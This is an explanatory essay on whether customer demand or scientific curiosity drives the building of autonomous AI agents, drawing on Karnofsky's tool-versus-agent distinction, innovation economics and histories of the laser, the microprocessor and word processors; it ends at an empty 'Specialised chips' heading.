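# Will commercial demand or scientific curiosity drive the development of autonomous AI agents?

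## What exactly is the claim about narrow tools and general agents?

An autonomous AI agent is a system that takes a goal from a person and works towards it over many steps, without anyone approving each step. If asked to fix a bug, for example, it reads the code, changes it, runs the tests, and tries again if a test fails, and the person may see nothing until the work is finished. Most of the AI that people used before about 2023 returned an answer, such as a translation, a route, or the probability that an email was spam, and left the rest to the user. Companies now sell both kinds. People disagree about why the autonomous kind exists and how far it will go. One view is that the economy has no real need for it, because specialised software can do the useful work and customers will buy that. On this view, only researchers who want to see what is possible would bother to build a general-purpose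 machine that acts by itself.

Whether that view is right affects how easily the development of autonomous agents could be stopped. If curiosity is the only motive, a change in researchers' or funders' interests could end it. With paying customers, anyone who wanted to stop it would have to override market demand.

### Two scales that people often merge

The argument runs together a question about range and a question about who acts.

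A narrow AI system is designed for one task or a small family of tasks, such as reading chest X-rays, while a general system can take on many unrelated tasks, including ones its makers did not plan for. Tools and agents differ in who acts. A tool informs or assists a person, who decides and acts at each step, whereas an agent takes many steps towards a goal without approval for each. Autonomy is how much a system does between human decisions. A system that drafts one email for a person to send has very little, and one that handles a week of correspondence and reports on Friday has a lot.

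The field has no agreed definitions, so these are a choice. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed how researchers use the word "agent" and found large differences even between the leading companies. OpenAI defines agents by whether they do tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic defines them by whether a language model directs its own process. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, defines an agent as a language model that keeps a memory across interactions, makes multi-step plans, calls on outside software to carry them out, and may act without a person approving every step. The last part is the most useful for an economic question, because a buyer can check for it and decide whether to pay for it.

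(Engineers also use "tool" for something quite different, a function such as a web search that an agent calls while it works. An agent with fifty tools in that sense is still an agent.)

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, graded autonomy and generality separately, each from 0 to 5. They adapted the autonomy scale from the one the car industry uses for self-driving vehicles. At 0 a system can act only as a person dictates, and at 5 it performs all tasks without oversight. On generality, 1 means a single speciality and 5 the whole range of human mental work. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, got 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. A Waymo driverless car got 4 and 2. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot, got 2 and 3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to outside software, got 3 and 3. The grades are the two researchers' own judgement,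 and four hand-picked systems cannot establish how the scales relate in general. They do show that a more autonomous system isn't always more general, since the Waymo car was the most autonomous of the four but less general than ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Karnofsky's distinction

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an early and influential statement of the difference between a tool and an agent. He was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed a very capable AI would be an agent.

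A tool and an agent differ in one line of a program. Both work out which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then executes that action, while a tool shows a person the best action, its likely effects, and the scores of the alternatives. Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. He also cited the chess program Rybka. Some programs could run either way. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, ran in what Karnofsky called "agent mode" on television, but it could have listed its candidate answers with a score for each.

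Karnofsky concluded from this that the default assumption should be that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability) would work as a tool. Nearly all existing software ran as a tool, and wherever the code that calculates is separate from the code that acts on the result, a programmer can leave out the code that acts.

A programmer who leaves out the executing part can also add it later, as a commenter pointed out in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread from the same year. Karnofsky himself described how a tool might gradually gain autonomy. Once people had seen that the system's proposals for collecting data worked as intended, they could let it skip particular steps of human review. It is also harder to separate out the executing part when a system has to act to learn what to do next. Karnofsky's tool works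 from a fixed set of data, but a coding agent runs the program to find out whether its repair works, so each action adds to the data it uses to choose the next one. A person who wanted to approve every action would have to be present for the whole job.

Karnofsky's argument was about safety and how programmers write software. He did not forecast what customers would buy, so his argument supports the view under test here only indirectly. He also later gave it less weight. For a time, he thought the distinction between tools and agents was a strong candidate for why so few experts worried about AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he gave a different explanation, that no established field had the relevant expertise.

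### Four familiar systems

| System | Range | What it does without a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Nothing when it analyses a position for a player; every move when it plays a game online |
| Route planner | Finding routes | Nothing: the driver takes the route or ignores it |
| Driverless taxi | Driving, in the areas where it operates | The whole journey |
| Coding agent | Most kinds of software work, and a good deal of other work that software can do | Many steps, up to the point where a person reviews the result |

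The same chess engine is a tool when a player studies with it and an agent when it plays on a gaming site. Where a system falls between tool and agent therefore depends partly on how it is set up, while where it falls between narrow and general depends mostly on what its makers trained it to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases a governance scheme on this difference, with one set of levels for what an agent can do and another for what its owner allows. It puts advanced coding agents on the fourth of its five capability levels because they plan over many steps and coordinate several pieces of software. A company that insists on approving every change such an agent makes is still using it as a tool, which licence sales would not show.

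The route planner and the self-driving taxi both work out how to get across town, and both are narrow, but only the taxi drives there. Adding that ability took a great deal of engineering, but it did not require making the system more general.

### The claim in three steps

The view that only the curious would build general agents breaks down into a short argument:

1. Narrow tools can meet the economy's needs.
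2. Customers will therefore not pay for general agents.
3. So anyone who does build general agents will do it from scientific curiosity, the wish to find out what is possible with no buyer in mind.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, defended a version of the opening step in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* (2025), where he urged the industry to concentrate on "narrow, specialized A.I. tools engineered for particular problems". Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) develops a related but more elaborate idea, in which advanced AI is a collection of services. But one of Marcus's success stories is Waymo, the system that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded highest for autonomy. Its success supports building narrow systems, but a driverless car is a poor example of a tool because it acts on its own. We can therefore learn little from the success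 of specialised AI about whether people want AI that acts on its own.

The case that narrow tools are enough would be stronger if buyers with a free choice picked specialised products over general ones, on price and quality, for most of the work they pay for. It would be weaker if a large body of valuable work stayed out of reach because each task was too rare or too varied for anyone to build a system for it. Performance on a single task is weaker evidence than it looks. *Does generality pay?*, a forum essay, quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel's observation that it is easier to build one program for each Atari game than one program that plays them all well. The essay proposed watching GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for early evidence on whether generality has commercial value. Such evidence is now hard to interpret because many products that look narrow run on a foundation model,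 a single large model that a company trains once on broad data and then builds many products on. A contract-checking service of this sort shows that customers like narrow products, but also that somebody needed a general system to make one.

Another part of the argument concerns what customers will pay for. The forum post *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems* argues from comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do what it gives up least to do. People are relatively good at planning and machines at jobs like inspecting images in bulk, so most firms should hire people and buy technology that complements them. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar point in the *Steven Pinker* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that builders still use wood because nobody has found it worthwhile to make an exact substitute, and that a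 human-like machine might not be worth making either. The investor Phin Barnes, in *After automation*, called the market for AGI surprisingly small and saw the opportunity in models that are "good enough" at general reasoning. His claim is weaker than it first appears, because such a model is already some way from narrow.

Even if those writers are right about what narrow tools can do, the conclusion does not follow, because people often pay more for convenience when something cheaper would suffice. AI Impacts' *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* states the opposite expectation in a single sentence, without figures, that systems that pursue preferences of their own will often be commercially desirable relative to tools. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues at length that buyers want the result and have little use for advice on how to get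 it. The original claim also compares only narrow tools with general agents, though customers might want a narrow agent (the taxi) or a general tool (a chatbot that only answers questions).

The fair test of the claim about customers is whether they will pay more for a system that acts than for a version of the same system that only suggests. If they do so for several years, at a price that covers the cost of the version that acts, the claim is wrong. If they try it and go back to suggestions, or pay only while an investor subsidises it, the claim looks much better. The absence of buyers before anything is on sale is very weak evidence for the claim. In 2012, any demand for general agents was what economists call latent demand, which is demand for something that nobody can yet buy.

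The conclusion that only curiosity remains is the hardest part of the claim to defend, because it rules out every other motive. It would be supported if agents came mainly from universities and hobbyists, without sales forecasts, in projects that lapsed when the researchers lost interest. Budgets based on expected sales would count against it, as would any other motive strong enough to fund the work. There are at least four such motives besides demand and curiosity.

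Rivalry is one motive. Karnofsky reported the argument that people would build agents to gain power quickly and outrun other teams. A government may also pay for agents to gain military or economic advantage, and the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how the idea that AI is essential to American global dominance has become common sense. A laboratory may build agents to write its software and run its experiments, whether or not anyone outside buys them. Some founders and researchers believe that general AI is coming whatever they do, and feel a duty to be the ones who build it.

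### What it means to "drive" a technology

Part of the disagreement is over what "drive" means. It may mean having the idea first, paying for the costly development, or deciding what gets built next. Suppose a doctoral student wonders whether a language model could close a small firm's monthly accounts on its own, and writes a rough version over a summer. An investor hears about it and puts in twenty million dollars, because small firms already spend a great deal on bookkeepers. Customers then turn out to care mostly about chasing late invoices, so the company builds that next. Curiosity led to the idea and the rough version, but demand drove everything after that, since expected sales attracted the investment and customers' complaints determined what the company built next.

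The claim is about who will pay for autonomous agents, not who first thinks of them. Curious people may well have had the idea before any customer did, but that would not show that customers will refuse to pay. How far curious people can get without outside money depends on what an agent costs to build. In the 2012 discussion thread, one commenter held that people will build agents whatever the risk, because it is human nature to look behind the curtain. Another replied that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed for extreme fallout. But the second commenter conceded that such a bomb needs huge infrastructure and political will, whereas an agent should need only the knowledge of how to make one, once computers are powerful enough. That is true for a hobbyist who adapts an existing model into an agent at home, but not for whoever trains the model,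 because training a leading foundation model costs far more than any hobbyist can spend and someone has to be persuaded to fund it.

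## What do economists say starts a new technology, demand or science?

Economists have argued for decades about why people pay to develop technology that does not exist yet, such as a new foundation model. Some hold that expected sales determine which inventions people make, a view known as demand-pull. Others hold that advances in knowledge determine this and that people find uses for the inventions afterwards, a view known as technology-push.

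Technology-push is easy to confuse with curiosity. A company may take up a scientific advance purely for money, because the advance has made a product cheaper to develop. So even if the science clearly came first, the people who built the product may still have had a buyer in mind.

Public money has often depended on the answer. In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense traced 710 events behind its satellites, aircraft and missiles in a study called Project Hindsight. It reported that a recognised defence need had prompted nearly 95% of them, and undirected science 0.3%. The National Science Foundation, which funds much undirected science, responded with a study called TRACES. It followed 341 research events behind five technologies, including the video recorder and the contraceptive pill, and concluded that basic research dominates when the history is traced back about thirty years. Nemet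 (2007), who recounts both studies in a doctoral thesis on energy innovation, thinks the fight over federal budgets may have led both sides to word their claims more strongly.

### Schmookler's railroads

The economist Jacob Schmookler looked for an answer in patent records, which go back further than people's memories of why projects began. In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962), he counted American patents in railroads (90,000), farming (83,000), papermaking (38,000) and petroleum refining (12,000), and compared the counts with investment in each industry.

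Railroads had the best data. For about a century, patents on locomotives, rails, brakes and signals rose and fell with railroad spending on track and equipment. Railroad share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Patents usually changed direction one to three years after investment did. Schmookler gave this lag little weight, since the Patent Office took a year or more to grant a patent and the investment figures recorded installations rather than decisions. He concluded only that patents and investment moved together.

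Patents and investment could have moved together because inventions caused the investment, so he looked for signs of that. If each wave of invention had set off the next wave of investment, investment would have peaked a cycle after patents, in the 1920s, but both peaked around 1910. He then tried a list of about 250 important railroad inventions, in case these led investment and minor ones followed it. Even though he chose whichever date favoured this idea when a date was doubtful, the important inventions showed no consistent lead over investment.

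Schmookler reasoned that the profit from a better brake depends on how many brakes the railroads are buying. He acknowledged that many inventors start for other reasons, and that a man with "an irrepressible urge to improve things" may begin as soon as he notices a problem. But if the solution takes years, the inventor's early enthusiasm fades, and he is more likely to continue when sales of the product are high. Schmookler offered this as conjecture, and it is a plausible account of how curiosity and demand can both drive one project.

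He also asked the researchers who compiled his lists of important inventions, roughly 1,000 across the four industries, to note whatever had prompted each one. Most of the records did not mention a cause. Where they did, it was almost always an industrial problem, and a scientific discovery was the direct stimulus in only one or two cases. Schmookler compared science to a reference book that inventors take off the shelf when they need it. (He had left improved plants such as hybrid corn out of the farming list, and admitted that science might have looked more important with them in.)

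Two features of the study limit how far it applies to general AI systems. Schmookler acknowledged that the pioneer inventions that create an industry came before the investment, so his finding covers only what happens afterwards. He also left out inventions that many industries use, such as motors, engines and bearings, because he could not assign them to any one industry.

### Adding the state of knowledge

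In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), Schmookler compared industries with one another. Across as many as 23 industries, investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the variation in the number of patents on equipment for each industry. An industry that invested twice as much attracted about twice as many patents. When he instead sorted patents by the industry that produced the invention, that industry's sales accounted for about 43% of the variation. He attributed the difference to chemical and electronics firms having more science to draw on, which let them produce more inventions per dollar of sales, though they made those inventions for whichever industries would buy them.

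That result came from a few rather old-fashioned industries. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, tested it on a much wider group, using 15,112 patents that 443 large American companies had received over ten months in 1976 and 1977. Four students read the patents and recorded which of 245 industries each one came from and which would use it.

The link with demand was still there, but it was weaker. Investment by the industries using the equipment accounted for 54% of the variation in equipment patents, while industries' purchases of materials accounted for only 15% of the variation in materials patents. Patents also no longer rose in proportion to investment. Scherer estimated that an industry with twice the investment drew about 60% more equipment patents.

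Scherer then looked at the industries where the inventions originated, whose sales alone accounted for 24% of the variation in patents. Before running any analysis, he had sorted the industries into seven groups by how rich their scientific and technical knowledge seemed to be. Sales and these groups together accounted for 81%. Organic chemicals and electronics produced far more patents per dollar of sales than mechanical industries, while industries such as textile weaving and cement making produced fewer.

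That is strong evidence that sales are not the only factor, though the seven broad groups also reflect any other differences between those industries, including how readily their firms patent. Car makers spent $3.55 million on research and development for every patent, against an average of $588,000 for all the companies. Scherer attributed the difference to spending on styling and testing models. Like Schmookler, he also had to discard inventions with broad uses, which made up 34% of the patents in his sample.

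### Needs and demand

Other researchers had asked firms how their innovations began. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), cite a tally of more than a thousand successful innovations in which almost three-quarters started from a perceived market need and about a quarter from a technical opportunity. Figures like these persuaded many people that demand drove innovation.

Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed a number of such studies and judged the findings seriously flawed and in many cases invalid. Their main complaint was that the studies counted almost anything as demand. In economics, demand means how much people will buy at each price, given their incomes and the prices of other things. Need is a much looser term. Suppose a discovery in physics cuts the cost of a sensor by 90%, and factories start buying sensors.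 A manager at the sensor company might well tell an interviewer that the firm had recognised a need. But the factories already had that need, and they started buying because the discovery made the sensor cheap.

It is easy to make the same mistake with AI agents. Nearly everyone would like to hand over tedious work, and people have long wanted to, but we can't infer much from that about how many would pay $200 a month for software that does it, or whether $200 would cover the cost.

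AcaWiki's *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, an online summary of the same article, lists more of its objections. Some of the studies chose their cases by outcome, even though many failed products also began with a perceived need. Some left out basic research, and some measured how an invention spread rather than where it came from. Mowery and Rosenberg held that demand and knowledge must both be present at the same time. Fifteen years later, Chidamber and Kon (1994) reviewed eight key studies in *A research retrospective of innovation inception and success* and found that the studies together still did not settle the question.

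### Two attempts to join the accounts

In 1982, the Italian economist Giovanni Dosi proposed an account of what demand and science each do in starting a new technology. According to Nemet, Dosi doubted the demand-pull assumptions that producers can recognise a need for a kind of product nobody has seen, and that firms have an almost unlimited stock of techniques for meeting any need they recognise.

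Dosi's alternative was the technological paradigm, which he adapted from the historian Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences change. A paradigm is a shared way of solving a chosen set of technical problems using particular scientific principles and materials. Once engineers have settled on one, they improve it along a fairly predictable path, which Dosi called a trajectory, and prices and customers influence how far and how fast they go. A new paradigm depends much more on new science and the institutions that support it. At that stage, the market mostly selects among candidates that researchers have already produced.

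Kline and Rosenberg focused more on how people innovate than on where paradigms come from. They objected to the "linear model", in which research leads to development, then production, then marketing. In their "chain-linked" model, the main path starts with a design for a possible market and continues through testing, redesign, production and sale. Information flows back at every step, especially from users, whose complaints shape the next design.

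Research happens alongside this chain. An engineer who gets stuck first tries what is already known, then asks colleagues, reads the literature and consults specialists, and calls for new research only if all of that fails. New instruments and machines also help scientists, and design problems can lead to new science. Thomas Edison had to pay a mathematician to work out the parallel circuit for his lighting system. Sometimes a technology works without a scientific explanation. Kline and Rosenberg mention a distinguished engineer who tried and failed to analyse the stability of a bicycle with a rider, a century after people had begun riding bicycles.

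Kline and Rosenberg called the contest between market pull and technology push artificial, because every market need leads to a design and every successful design changes the market. That may be right for a product that has been on sale for years, but it explains less about how a new technology starts, and they made an exception for that case. They wrote that research seldom sparks an innovation, but that the few it does spark are often revolutionary, and they gave semiconductors, lasers and genetics as examples.

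They also warned against treating later improvement as minor. The economist John Enos studied four new oil-refining processes and found that introducing a process cut costs by an average of 1.5% a year, while improving it afterwards cut them by considerably more. American power stations burned seven pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s, without any single invention that most people could name. If demand mainly drives improvement, it still drives much of what makes a technology useful.

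### Newer evidence from drugs, wind turbines and factories

Counting railroad patents, as Schmookler did, cannot settle whether demand drives invention. Better products sell more, so a large market may be a result of invention as well as its cause. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, got around this problem by studying the American drug industry. As the baby-boom generation aged, the number of people likely to need each kind of medicine changed for reasons unrelated to drug research. They worked out which age groups used each category of drug, calculated how its potential market had changed over about thirty years, and compared this with the new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration approved.

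Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1% larger potential market led to about 6% more new drugs. Many of these were generics, which copy existing medicines, but the increase was still about 4% for non-generic drugs and between 4% and 6% for drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the United States. These effects look large partly because they are measured against potential markets. A 1% rise in the potential market went with a rise of about 4% in actual sales, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to actual sales. The results also suggest that drug companies anticipated market changes, with research responding ten to twenty years ahead.

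A later study, *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker effect. At the average market size, each additional new drug required an extra $1.8 billion in revenue over the life of the patents. Even so, both studies find that a bigger market brings more drugs, and the ageing of a generation is one of the cleanest tests economists have of this effect.

Demand-pull explains wind power less well. Nemet (2009), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, studied a period when government policies created a multi-billion-dollar market for wind power. Over that period, applications for highly cited patents, a common sign of important inventions, fell steeply. Nemet gives three reasons. The industry had quickly settled on one design, which left little room in the market for very different ones. Nobody knew how long the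 policies would last, which discouraged inventions that take years to pay off. Government research funding had also declined. But in his thesis, which covers wind power in California, Nemet found that the same sort of policy put turbines into use and led to improvements once they were running.

*Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (Hötte, 2021) tests both explanations across 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012. It links the industries in two overlapping networks, one based on the goods they buy from each other and the other on citations between their patents. If demand pulls invention, an industry's market should grow before its patents do. If technology pushes it, growth in patents among the industries whose patents it cites should come before growth in its own patents and sales.

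The evidence supported only technology push. A 1% increase in an industry's importance in the patent network was associated with a market about 0.1% larger five years later. New knowledge in the industries it drew on was associated with growth in both its sales and its patents. None of the market measures had a significant effect on later patenting. The results were strongest after 2000.

This result is surprising because it casts doubt even on the modest claim that demand steers everyday improvement. The method may partly explain it. The data come in five-year steps, and railroad patents moved within a year or two of investment, so a quick response could fall inside a single step. Patents are also a poor record of how firms adapt and spread a technology, as Hötte says. The result also conflicts with an earlier study by Geroski and Walters, cited by Hötte, in which changes in manufacturing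 output led to changes in innovation and not the reverse.

Overall, the evidence roughly supports the view that demand is better at steering improvements to a technology than at starting a new one. Important inventions came first at the outset in all four of Schmookler's industries. Nemet's thesis cites the economist Vivien Walsh, who similarly found that in chemicals, breakthroughs mattered more in the early years and demand mattered more once the technology had matured. Wind power also fits the pattern. The drug results fit less neatly, because the more radical drugs responded to market size at least as strongly as the others. But a new molecule for a familiar disease is radical only in a limited sense, because the company can count the patients in advance and already knows how to run the research.

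### The arithmetic of a risky project

A simple formula helps to explain why demand should work better in some places than in others:

expected profit = P × V − R

P is the chance that the project succeeds technically, V is what the market would be worth to the firm if it did, and R is the cost of the research. Greater demand, from more customers or richer ones, raises V, while scientific advances raise P and lower R.

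Suppose a project has a $1 billion market, a 1% chance of success and a research cost of $50 million. (All the figures in this part are invented.) It brings in $10 million on average, so a firm expects to lose $40 million and doesn't pursue it. If the market doubles to $2 billion, the expected loss only falls to $30 million. If a scientific advance instead raises the chance of success to 10% while the market stays at $1 billion, the firm expects to make $50 million.

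| Case | P | V | R | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | $1bn | $50m | −$40m |
| Market doubles | 1% | $2bn | $50m | −$30m |
| Science advances | 10% | $1bn | $50m | +$50m |

The comparison favors science because it sets a doubling of V against a tenfold rise in P. A tenfold rise in V would have had the same effect. The argument depends on the fact that a discovery can make something nearly impossible merely difficult within a few years, while markets seldom grow tenfold in that time.

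Whatever the example, an extra dollar of market value raises expected profit by P dollars, where P is the chance of success. When P is 1%, another $100 million of demand is worth $1 million to the firm, which will hardly affect its decision. When P is 60%, the same demand is worth $60 million. A routine improvement with a 60% chance of success, a market worth $100 million and a research cost of $50 million has an expected profit of $10 million. If the market shrinks by a quarter, the firm should expect to lose $5 million and will drop the project. So firms improving a proven design will respond to small changes in demand, while firms attempting something unlikely to succeed will ignore large ones, which is mostly what the studies found.

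Demand made the difference for synthetic rubber once the science was known. Kline and Rosenberg report that researchers had largely completed the basic science before the First World War, but natural rubber was cheap, so hardly anybody bothered to make the synthetic kind. The Second World War cut off much of the natural supply, prices rose, and synthetic rubber became worth making at almost any cost. By the end of the war, producers had learned to make it cheaply enough to keep a peacetime market.

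Acemoglu and Linn's model of the drug industry has a similar structure. Let π be the yearly profit of the company with the best drug of some type, r the interest rate, and n the number of better drugs that arrive each year. Each arrival ends the leader's profits, so the leading position is worth π / (r + n). If a dollar of research yields δ new drugs on average, companies will spend more on research until a dollar spent returns exactly a dollar:

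δ × π / (r + n) = 1, and therefore n = δπ − r

Demand determines π and science determines δ. The model multiplies the two, so raising one has little effect when the other is close to zero. If δπ is less than r, nobody researches that type of drug, even if many people are ill.

Neither formula includes curiosity, which matters when somebody goes ahead despite a negative expected profit. In the starting case, a patron who wanted to satisfy a researcher's curiosity would have to be willing to lose $40 million on average. Schmookler noticed a less expensive route. An employer may pay for a project because new knowledge has made it cheaper, while the inventors pursue it mainly because they find it interesting. Both curiosity and business then drive the project.

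In practice nobody knows P. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, Rosenberg starts from the observation that technological change is highly uncertain, and says the high failure rates of innovating firms are hardly surprising. In the example with a $1 billion market, the project breaks even when P is 5%. An investor who puts P at 3% expects to lose $20 million, and one who puts it at 8% expects to make $30 million. They could agree about demand and still make opposite decisions, so a change of opinion about what is technically possible can greatly increase investment without any change in demand.

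### How far this carries over to AI agents

The economists' evidence suggests that researchers, not customers, would produce the first workable general agents, but not that customers would be missing afterwards. Once a few systems work, anyone who wants to build a similar one has a better chance of success, so demand that made no difference before begins to matter.

The evidence is much weaker for general-purpose technologies. Schmookler excluded motors and engines, and Scherer excluded a third of his patents, because the inventions were useful in too many industries. They would have excluded a foundation model that people use for contracts, code and customer service for the same reason. The best evidence that demand steers invention therefore comes from equipment with a narrow purpose, and it could overstate or understate the role of demand in developing general systems. A general system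 may have a very large V, made up of many small markets that would never show up in one industry's investment. It may also have no particular group of customers asking for it, which would leave the developer without complaints to guide what to build.

None of these studies has direct evidence of motives except Schmookler's notes on what had prompted each invention, and those were mostly blank. A patent does not record whether the inventor wanted to get rich or to find something out. The studies also cover industries very different from AI. Hötte's are all in manufacturing, which does not include software companies. Drug companies could estimate a market decades ahead by counting people of a certain age, but in 2015 a laboratory had no existing group of users to count when projecting sales of general agents, so it had to guess V as well as P.

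Nemet's second reason for the decline in wind patents does seem to apply to AI agents. Inventors avoided slow projects because they did not trust the market to last. If the companies that sell agents, or their investors, are similarly unsure what customers will spend in five years, they will probably favour quick improvements to current designs over research that might replace those designs, even while sales are growing fast.

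Sales figures alone will not show whether demand or science is driving the development of agents. Better agents attract more customers, and the income pays for further improvements, so revenue and ability would rise together whichever one started the process. Acemoglu and Linn could separate the two only because a generation grew older regardless of what drug companies did. A comparable test for agents would need a change in demand unrelated to progress in AI, such as a sudden shortage of workers in one occupation, and a record of whether developers then turned to that occupation's work.

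## What drove earlier general-purpose and autonomous machines?

Patent counts provide little information about machines with many uses, or about why people built them. Histories of particular machines provide some of this information, because historians can often find out who paid for the work and what they hoped to get from it.

Six useful cases are the laser, the microprocessor, the office word processor, the specialised computer chip, the driverless car, and Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The questions for each are who paid first, whether there was a buyer, and whether the general or autonomous version beat the narrow one, and why.

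### The laser

The laser is the usual example of an invention that came before its uses. *Hughes Research Laboratories*, a short history from the American Physical Society, quotes Irnee D'Haenens, who helped build the first one, as calling the laser "a solution seeking a problem."

*The Birth of the Laser* (Bromberg, 1988) examines why American scientists took up laser research between 1957 and 1960, and how they funded it. Its account makes the laser look less aimless. In 1954 Charles Townes, a physicist at Columbia University, built the first maser, which does with microwaves what a laser does with light. In September 1957 he worked out that the same method should work at visible wavelengths. In his application for Air Force funding the next year, he mentioned uses in measuring length and in spectroscopy, the study of substances through the light they absorb or give off. Gordon Gould, a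 graduate student at Columbia, had written down his own design by November 1957 and had the notebook notarised. He listed radar and communication among the possible uses, and thought a focused beam might heat heavy water enough to start nuclear fusion.

People had many uses in mind for a laser before anyone had built one, but no customers were waiting for one. The money came from organisations that could afford to take the risk. Gould joined a small research company called TRG, which asked the Pentagon's new research agency, ARPA, for $300,000. ARPA was interested in beam weapons and had more money than it could easily spend, so it gave TRG $999,000.

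Theodore Maiman beat TRG to the first working laser in May 1960, at the research laboratories of the Hughes Aircraft Company. According to *The light fantastic*, an article from the optics society SPIE, his $50,000 budget had to cover his own salary and his assistants', and his bosses questioned whether a laser would be useful to the company.

According to Bromberg, Hughes let Maiman carry on because trained scientists were scarce in the 1950s, and companies competed for them by offering freedom to choose their own research as well as higher pay. The number of industrial laboratories in the United States rose from about 3,000 in 1950 to more than 5,400 in 1960. Maiman's project is hard to classify as commercial or scientific because Hughes wanted profits but, to attract and keep scientists, paid for work that its own managers doubted would bring any.

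Reputation and rivalry mattered too. William Smith, who ran the IBM group that built two of the early lasers, expected the technology to be useful to the company and thought the research would make its new laboratory better known. Once Maiman had his first results, his managers pressed him to publish because they feared Columbia would beat them. Bromberg recounts that teams had five kinds of laser working by the end of 1960.

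Some uses of the laser followed quickly. In December 1961, doctors at a New York hospital used a ruby laser to destroy a tumour on a patient's retina, according to the magazine Invention & Technology. But the laser weapons that the popular press had talked about failed to appear, and people began to wonder what the laser was for, a Hughes veteran named Byren recalled in Scientific American's *Key Moments in the Laser's First Half Century*.

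The question of general versus narrow machines hardly applies to the laser, because it had no narrow competitor. Townes and the others discovered a general method, and manufacturers then used it to make many lasers, each suited to a particular job.

### The microprocessor

Intel's first microprocessor grew out of a 1969 order from Busicom, a Japanese calculator company, for the chips in a new desktop calculator. Intel was a year old and mostly made memory chips. At the time, engineers designed the logic of every chip for one purpose, so each new product needed new chips. This made development extremely expensive, according to Intel, and there were too few engineers to do it.

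Busicom's design needed a lot of chips, each with many pins to connect it to the others. Intel engineer Ted Hoff worried that the company would struggle to make them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Chip Hall of Fame*, he proposed halving the number of chips to four. One would hold the program, one would hold data, one would connect the set to other equipment, and the fourth, the 4004, would carry out the program's instructions. Intel presented this design to Busicom in October 1969.

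The price probably helped to persuade them. *Robert Noyce And The Road To El Dorado*, from the chip-history newsletter The Chip Letter, reports that Intel's co-founder Robert Noyce thought each set of the original design would cost more than $300 to make. Intel agreed to supply 60,000 sets of the new design for $60 each.

Busicom wanted a calculator and had no particular wish for a general-purpose processor, but such a processor turned out to be the cheapest way to get the calculator. The general-purpose design solved its supplier's shortage of design time and manufacturing capacity.

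Busicom also kept exclusive rights to the chips, so Intel could not sell them to anyone else. According to Hackaday's *Inventing the Microprocessor* (2018), handheld calculators had appeared at $150 while Busicom's desktop models cost $1,000, and the company could no longer pay the agreed price for its chips. Kent State University's museum entry *BUSICOM Calculator (1971)* records that Busicom withdrew the calculator and sold the rights back to Intel. Had the calculator sold well, Busicom would have had much less reason to give up the rights.

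Even then, Intel's staff were unsure whether to sell the chip. Some doubted that it could run anything except a calculator. Others worried that computer companies, which bought Intel's memory chips, would see Intel as a competitor. Federico Faggin, who led the detailed design, showed that the chip could do more by using a 4004 to run a machine for testing 4004s. Intel put the chip on general sale in November 1971, and Hackaday describes college students banging on the company's door after the press covered it.

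A survey of customers in 1970 would have found almost no demand for a microprocessor. The demand was latent, and Intel's engineers disagreed about whether it existed.

### Word processors and personal computers

Word processing was a good business before personal computers arrived. In 1964 IBM began selling an electric typewriter that stored text on magnetic tape, so a typist could correct a letter without retyping it. In 1976 Wang Laboratories introduced a system with a screen. Law firms, insurers and government departments bought these machines and understood their use, since they already employed many typists. Wang, which also made small business computers, had sales of about $3 billion a year by the late 1980s.

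The first personal computers had no such market. The Altair 8800, released in 1975 with an Intel microprocessor, was a kit for hobbyists and was poorly suited to practical tasks like writing letters. Many early buyers wanted to see what they could make a computer do, so curiosity did pay for some of this, though it was the curiosity of customers spending a few hundred dollars each.

Businesses became interested in personal computers when software they needed became available. VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program, went on sale for the Apple II in 1979. IBM's personal computer followed in August 1981, at $1,565 for a basic version without a screen or disk drive. An office that bought a complete machine for its accounts could also use it to write letters by buying another program.

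At first the dedicated machines were better at word processing. They had keys labelled for each editing task, and their makers trained the typists. But software companies could copy those advantages. Connecticut Mutual, an insurance company that used both Wang word processors and IBM personal computers, commissioned a program that made the IBM machine work much like the Wang. The developer then sold it to other customers under the name MultiMate. Wang brought out a personal computer in 1982, but it could not run programs written for IBM's. Wang filed for bankruptcy in August 1992.

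This case is evidence against the idea that customers will settle for narrow products. They had a narrow machine that worked well, and they replaced it with a general one that was worse for a time. But most of them bought a computer to run two or three programs, each as narrow as a Wang word processor, so the case doesn't show that they wanted generality for its own sake. They bought a general machine because it was the cheapest way to get several narrow ones, and because microprocessor manufacturers were making it cheaper every year.

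### Specialised chips

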